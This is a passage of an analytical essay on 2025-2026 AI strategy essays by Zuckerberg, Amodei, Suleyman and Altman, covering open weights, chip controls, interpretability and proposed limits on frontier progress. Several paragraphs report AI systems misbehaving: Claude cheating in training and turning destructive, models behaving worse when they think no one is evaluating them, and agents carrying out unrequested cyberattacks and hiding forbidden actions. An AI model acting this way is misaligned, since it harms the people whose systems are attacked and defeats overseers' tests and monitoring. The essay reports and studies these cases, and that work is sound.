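The main objection is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that hosts its own model can ban a user, correct a fault or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can keep the faulty version and train away its refusals. More computing power also doesn't help defenders when they have to wait for something else, such as for an update to reach users. The research group Epoch AI gave an example in October 2026, listed in its *Open-weight models*. GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, took security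 fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had found and fixed the flaws first, but users were still exposed until the update arrived.

Open models have stayed close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model's release a public closed model first reached the same score.

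| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open model, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its own index. But public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

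Zuckerberg correctly predicted that open models would be competitive, but he was wrong to expect Llama to become the most advanced model family in the industry from 2025. The strongest open models now come from China, and the best American one is Amazon's. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, which runs to August 2026, includes no Meta model after Llama 3.1.

### A superintelligence for each person

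Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 30 July 2025 with a much shorter essay, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was in sight. Meta would give everyone a personal superintelligence that would know them well, help with their own goals and probably run on glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. By contrast, he said, others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". The closest match to this dole in the earlier essays is Altman's 2021 equity fund, though Altman meant the fund to make people owners.

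The essay offered little detail, and Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI 'superintelligence'*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming. Most of the attention went to Zuckerberg's remark that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might release less. Meta did hold back, but in August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in the company's *The Future is for Everyone* that it would "resume releasing some open source models soon". PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, pointed out that he gave no model, licence or date. By October Lambert listed Meta's newer Muse models alongside Llama as open-weight. The legal threat had also receded, since Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

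One reason Zuckerberg could give Llama away in 2024 was that Meta did not sell access to models. That reason has since weakened, because in 2026 he planned to auction extra computing power, and an open model that anyone can host would compete with that.

The 2026 essay generalizes the earlier safety argument. Zuckerberg denied that any single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. Safety would come from a balance of power among many systems with different owners. He argued that courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He made the same argument about cybersecurity days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. His auction would give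 everyone some access and a few people much more. PPC Land objected that he left out this case when he compared a single owner with universal access.

The inability to recall open models after release also limits his approach to biological weapons. He thought the risk was hard to judge, because few people have made such weapons even though it has been possible for decades, and he wanted to change strategy if harmful examples emerged. That policy is workable for closed models, but for open ones the change would apply only to later releases.

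Zuckerberg recognised that self-improving AI could upset the balance, because it might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt and so outweigh everyone else with a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposed that companies put only enough computing power into self-improvement to stay competitive and devote the significant majority to people's own goals. Given his own figure, this looks inadequate. A system with a tenth of the computing power and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would have about eleven times the effective capacity of the other nine tenths. The balance would survive only if the gains spread quickly to everyone else. He observed that rivals copy innovations within months, but that is true of research done by people and may not hold for research done by AI.

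### Chips after DeepSeek

Amodei also wanted a balance of power, but one that favoured democracies, and he thought chips would determine it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. R1 seemed to show that a company could approach the American frontier for a few million dollars, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that restricting China's access to advanced chips had become more important, even though R1's apparent low cost made the restrictions look pointless. He based his argument on three dynamics of AI progress.

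1. Scaling: models improve predictably with spending, as in Altman's first observation. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase raises the share of important coding tasks a model can solve by 20 percentage points.
2. Shifting the curve: better methods and hardware make a given level of ability cheaper, by perhaps a factor of four each year. Companies spend the savings on more capable models.
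3. Shifting the paradigm: now and then developers find something new to scale. In 2024 it was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. Companies had spent so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains.

Amodei thought the real achievement was V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million for V3. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions. A year of ordinary progress would cut the cost by a factor of four, and he judged V3 weaker by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a model on trend would cost an eighth as much. Eight times $6 million is $48 million, roughly what he said Sonnet had cost, so V3 was on trend at best. R1 added the new kind of training while it was still cheap, and several companies could have done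 the same. The $6 million also excluded research and equipment. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion.

He based his conclusion about chips on the second dynamic. If companies reinvest every saving, cheaper training makes each chip more valuable without reducing the number they want. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China could get the chips, it might use more of its AI for military purposes and take "a commanding lead on the global stage". If it could not, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI would help to build better AI. He accepted that smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips, but doubted that anyone could hide a trade worth $100 billion.

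404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed this up as a choice between living under all-powerful AI owned by Americans or by the Chinese. The jibe is fair insofar as Amodei said little about who would restrain the winner. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed how to reconcile the controls with his hope that AI would benefit everyone. He wrote in the essay that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not medicine, but the same chips can be used for both.

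A more practical objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, described Huawei as increasingly central to Chinese AI. Yet Amodei's judgement that Huawei would not catch up soon has held so far. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated for Epoch AI that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

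In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and expected it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China is not as short of buildings and power. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi counted over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the US.

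Chinese models are not far behind American ones, even though the controls have kept chips scarce. At Amodei's rate of a factor of four a year, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the computing power would need more than two years to catch up with today's frontier, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind. American companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer. Parekh's explanation is that Chinese companies also used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented others in data centres just outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American ones. In November 2026 the US government and American labs moved against all three practices. If the gap does not widen over the next year or two, it will be hard to argue that chips are decisive.

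### Looking inside the models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei argued that democracies could use a year or two of an American lead to learn how their models work. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Amodei pointed out that nobody programs a language model to choose one word over another. Developers set the conditions and the model grows, much as a plant does, into billions of numbers that no one can read directly. Developers therefore can neither prove nor rule out that a model has learned to deceive people. Asking the model is unreliable, because a deceptive model could lie.

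Researchers first studied single neurons, the small units that make up a network. Some neurons in image models detected wheels or cars, but most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated concepts. This happens because a model packs in more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Researchers then found that a mathematical tool called a sparse autoencoder could pick out combinations of neurons, called features, that each corresponded to one concept. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspected that even a small model has a billion or more. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

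Circuits are groups of features that carry out a step of reasoning. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates its "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

To test whether these methods could catch a dangerous model, Anthropic had one team plant a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and Amodei stressed that some had made good use of interpretability tools. But a team that was not allowed to use interpretability features also found the flaw, by examining the training data and writing parts of the model's responses itself. A team that could only converse with the model failed. The result is better evidence for giving auditors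 access to a model and its training data than for interpretability in particular.

Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He worried that powerful AI would arrive first, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He asked other companies to invest more in interpretability and governments to make developers disclose their safety practices. He did not yet want the law to require interpretability tests, because nobody knew what such a law should specify.

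Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain models' mechanisms completely, which had proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's researchers had made a similar move a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

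Lindsey's reasons support much of Amodei's worry. In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. Since then AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking". A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor by reading its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

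The change of direction leaves the 2027 goal in place. It may be possible to detect a model's problems without fully understanding the model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding every cell. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support the monitors Anthropic runs on its products. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence, and it has about a year left to meet the goal.

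### AI that seems conscious

Amodei mentioned in passing that opacity also makes it hard to judge whether an AI system is sentient and deserves rights. Suleyman thought that question was itself becoming a danger. In an August 2025 essay, he described "Seemingly Conscious AI", a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it has inner experience. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but he expected many people to come to believe they were, grow attached to their AI, and campaign for its rights and even citizenship.

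Suleyman listed eight abilities that would together create the impression of consciousness: fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long and accurate memory, claims of subjective experience, a sense of self, intrinsic motivation, planning towards goals of its own, and autonomy. These abilities reinforce one another. For example, a system that remembers what it said about its likes and dislikes can repeat it consistently, which makes it seem to have a self. Suleyman thought developers could combine all eight within two or three years using existing or nearly finished technology. This would not happen by accident, so companies could choose not to do it. He wanted them to stop encouraging the idea that their systems are conscious, and to design AI that regularly reminds people what it is.

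He also called research on the welfare of AI models premature and dangerous. The philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and several colleagues had argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that companies should start assessing their models and prepare policies, because there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would be conscious in the near future. They did not claim that any already were. Larissa Schiavo of Eleos AI, a research group on AI welfare, replied to Suleyman that society can protect people from delusions about AI and study AI consciousness at the same time.

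His remedy also makes the question harder to answer. If developers train a model never to claim feelings, the absence of such claims is no evidence that it has none. The claims themselves are also weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing will produce them whether or not it has feelings. Interpretability might help by providing evidence from inside the model, but researchers haven't agreed on what to look for.

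Commercial pressure works against Suleyman's proposal. In 2026 Zuckerberg promised everybody a personal agent that would understand its owner's goals and work on them day and night. Such an agent needs at least the memory, planning and autonomy on Suleyman's list. A company could still build it without letting it claim to have experiences, and that may be the part of his proposal most likely to survive.

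### Superintelligence within limits

In November 2025 Suleyman extended the same idea to superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* announced a new team at Microsoft under his leadership. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from pursuing AGI on its own until the two companies revised it that October. Suleyman proposed AI that exceeds human ability on particular problems and stays within set limits, rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. The uses he named were a companion for everyone, medical diagnosis and clean energy. He tried to make containment part of the design, having looked in *The Coming Wave* for ways to contain technology from outside.

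His best example was a Microsoft diagnostic system that solved about 85% of difficult published medical cases, while experienced doctors managed about 20%. The doctors had to work without colleagues, books or software, which exaggerates the difference. The example also counts against specialised AI, because the system got its best results by coordinating queries to o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Amodei's first dynamic, that larger training runs improve a model across the board, may explain why. A company that trains only for medicine may fall behind one that trains a general model and applies it to medicine.

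Limits on autonomy may put a lab at an even greater disadvantage. Zuckerberg wrote in 2026 that any lab that does not let its AI direct a substantial share of the lab's computing power towards self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". If he is right, Suleyman's restraint works only when competitors share it or governments impose it. Customers might reward it in some fields, since banks and other users with little tolerance for error already avoid systems whose behaviour they cannot bound. But these customers have not made bounded systems the leaders, and in December 2026 a general-purpose system, Claude Fable 5.2, topped Raschka's comparison.

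## Calls to slow down and set limits, 2026

In 2026 Amodei and Altman both began to call for limits that would apply to every frontier lab. In January Amodei wanted laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices. By June he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, and by November he wanted a legal limit on the speed of progress. Altman argued in the spring that as many people as possible should have powerful AI, and in November he asked rival labs to agree on a limit to how intelligent AI may become.

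### Fifty million geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagined his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a literal country. Some 50 million people would appear somewhere in the world around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and able to take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He thought a competent national security adviser would probably call this the most serious threat in a century. He chose such an early date because AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, and he thought that within one or two years a generation of AI might build the next one by itself.

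He sorted the adviser's worries into five classes. The table gives one mechanism and one remedy for each of the first four.

| Risk | How it could happen | One of his remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Training gives a model a destructive personality that tests miss | Train models on a "constitution" that explains the values they should hold |
| Misuse for destruction | AI gives a malicious but unskilled person the expertise of a virologist | Filters that detect and block answers about biological weapons |
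| Misuse for seizing power | A dictator no longer needs people who might refuse his orders | Sell China's rulers no chips or chip-making tools |
| Economic disruption | AI takes over many kinds of mental work at once, faster than workers can adapt | Progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies |

The fifth class, indirect effects, covers whatever else might go wrong when a century of progress happens in a decade, such as people losing their sense of purpose.

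Amodei rejected the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. The argument is that training on many different goals teaches a model that power helps with all of them, so it learns to seek power in general. He replied that real models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one goal. He still expected training to produce strange behaviour, and feared that some of it would be persistent and destructive. In a small example at Anthropic, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, decided that it must be a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, because cheating with permission did not change how it saw itself.

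Amodei also attacked "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which he thought made a backlash inevitable. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay good in many respects but called this account false and the label a slur. He blamed the backlash mainly on powerful economic interests, and partly on people who relaxed because nothing terrible had happened yet. He also thought Amodei had misdescribed the pessimists. He argued that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with many goals has as much reason to seek it as an AI with one.

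Mowshowitz is right that the argument does not depend on a single goal. Amodei's point that nobody can predict from first principles what training will do to a model is better, but it is not reassuring, because a developer who cannot predict bad behaviour cannot rule it out either. Mowshowitz also objected that Amodei's thought experiment stops too early, because the fifty million geniuses would immediately start building something cleverer than themselves and the situation would not last.

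In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found the remedies more newsworthy than the warnings, most of which Amodei had given before. Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Amodei suggested that rich companies might one day keep paying employees whose work no longer had economic value, and he warned billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one designed by a mob. Kahn also called the essay a "novella-length marketing message", though he did not think this made Amodei insincere. He argued that business customers like cautious, controllable models, and that the constitution, which Amodei mentioned repeatedly, distinguishes Claude from its competitors.

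Kahn also checked Amodei's early 2025 forecast that AI would be writing up to 90% of code within six to nine months. That was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other companies the share was 20% to 40%. Amodei seems to be better at predicting what AI can do than how fast other companies will adopt it. His forecast that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years depends on both.

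### Permission to release

In January Amodei wrote that much stronger government action might become necessary, but only if there was stronger evidence of imminent danger. By June he thought there was. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules would probably have burdened companies and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, so that legislators could learn what to regulate later. He wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had since proved that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, including that of banks and infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon.

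Amodei now proposed regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. Developers would have to submit frontier models to testing and audits, and a model that failed could not be released or would have to be withdrawn. According to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), the rule would apply above a threshold of computing power, and outside testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and thought even more aggressive regulation might be needed later.

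The comparison with aircraft has two weaknesses. First, a model may behave better when it detects a test, which an aircraft cannot do. Amodei had reported in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests. When Anthropic's researchers made another model believe that nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Second, a developer uses a model internally before releasing it, possibly to build the next model. A regulator who waits for the release would miss that stage, so somebody would have to monitor it from inside the company.

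### Pacing the frontier

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed exactly that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as the first part of a plan he called pacing. Developers would keep training models and making technical progress, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

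The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside inspectors ongoing access like that of its employees. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank supervisors already work in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
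2. Democratic coordination. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some such agreements raise legal difficulties, so governments would have to support them.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Amodei had not supported a slowdown before. He wrote that the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter "made little sense" then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, so studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models go wrong in informative ways, and he believed one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

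This is a good argument about alignment experiments. Even Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, considers the pause letter a mistake. The argument is weaker for other uses of the extra time. In 2025 Amodei himself described a race between interpretability and powerful AI, and an earlier slowdown would have given interpretability researchers more time. In June 2026 he complained that policy was at least a year behind the technology. A delay in 2023 could have given legislators that year, though they would have known less about what to regulate.

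Amodei's argument also assumes that responsible labs have a large enough lead to use some of it for safety. Scott Alexander doubted this in 2023. Given the current gap with Chinese open-weight models, American labs could gain only about three months by slowing down alone. To get one or two years, Amodei needs either an agreement with China or export controls that widen the gap. His plan includes both, but he considers the agreement one of the harder parts.

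In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended that the whole industry take similar steps. He still thought a complete pause was infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but makes the whole field move faster by staying ahead.

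Anthropic took two further voluntary steps, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. For its next model, it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

Six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei wants. The 14-day wait is even shorter, but it would matter more as AI speeds up development. If a new generation takes six months to build, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI cut that to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by nearly half. The rule would limit developers to 26 generations a year however fast AI worked, but it does not limit how much more capable each generation can be.

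### Altman's turn to limits

Altman began the year more worried about who would control AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that the power of superintelligence would be held either by a handful of companies or by people in general, and that OpenAI wanted to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. He promised to resist the concentration of power and wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. The Decoder pointed out in *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* that he did not offer a third possibility, many competing providers. If decentralisation means only that everybody has access, OpenAI can be the central provider and still claim to decentralise.

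In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that automating everything would be both unfulfilling and dangerous. They wanted an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when necessary. Yet their first goal for OpenAI was an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI might be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment is too hard to solve quickly without AI's help. Amodei's proposed speed limit is aimed at the same feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, though OpenAI's plan keeps human researchers involved.

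Altman published his most restrictive proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, with Greg Brockman on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay on pacing. The essay treats human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence. It proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and says developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable themselves.

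Altman and Brockman would keep these limits even if alignment were perfect. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even then, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This goes further than Altman did in 2015, when he mainly feared a machine that pursued the wrong goal.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

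In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman suggested limiting the growth of capability but did not choose a unit for measuring it. OpenAI had one by the time of the November essay. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026) had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. If it always gives the correct fragment a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options. If the probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The loss figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns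 convert them, assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2 | about 50% |

If the labs set their first limit at a loss of 0.70, a lab that expected its next model to reach 0.69 would have to hold back until it met an agreed milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

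The 0.70 is an illustration, because OpenAI did not propose a number. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the essay also leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is true of the proposal as written, but a number and an inspector would make it a real constraint.

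A limit on perplexity would be hard to set well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Labs could find out that a limit was too loose only by reaching it. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same perplexity. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training, so a limit on perplexity would have done little to slow it.

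Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Second, developers can change the figure by altering the training data or the format of the test. Third, a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Figures from his post, tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate the first drawback.

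| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If closed models follow the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, which would still be a substantial slowdown. It might achieve less, since labs would move money into the kinds of training it didn't restrict. Ivanov also gave an extreme example of cheating, in which a developer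 makes a model that never writes the letter Z, giving it infinite perplexity without limiting its capability.

### Who decides, and who checks

The two companies agree that development should continue under limits, but their proposals divide the work differently.

| | Amodei and Anthropic | Altman and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Labs and democratic governments, with other governments where possible | Labs agree on common limits, while society decides how far AI should exceed people |
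| What they measure | General capability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research | Perplexity, with other measurements |
| Who checks | Embedded outside evaluators | Nobody named |
| Is law needed? | Yes, based on five principles | The November essay proposes shared standards without saying who would enforce them |

The last cell omits some of what Altman said in 2026. His June essay asked for an international body, and in September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin reported. But the November proposal begins with an agreement among labs, which fits poorly with his April principle that labs should not make the key decisions alone.

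The proposals would work better together. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), each lab measures perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check the figures or compare them between companies. Embedded evaluators could at least verify that a lab had used the same test each time and kept the test code out of the training data. They could also see whether a lab had simply shifted its effort to reinforcement learning.

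In August, before either company made its proposal, Zuckerberg had relied instead on a balance of power among many systems. Amodei had already argued against that idea in January, on the grounds that labs train their models in similar ways, so the systems might all fail in the same way at once. That objection also applies to limits on capability if every lab uses the same monitoring methods to decide when it is safe to exceed those limits.
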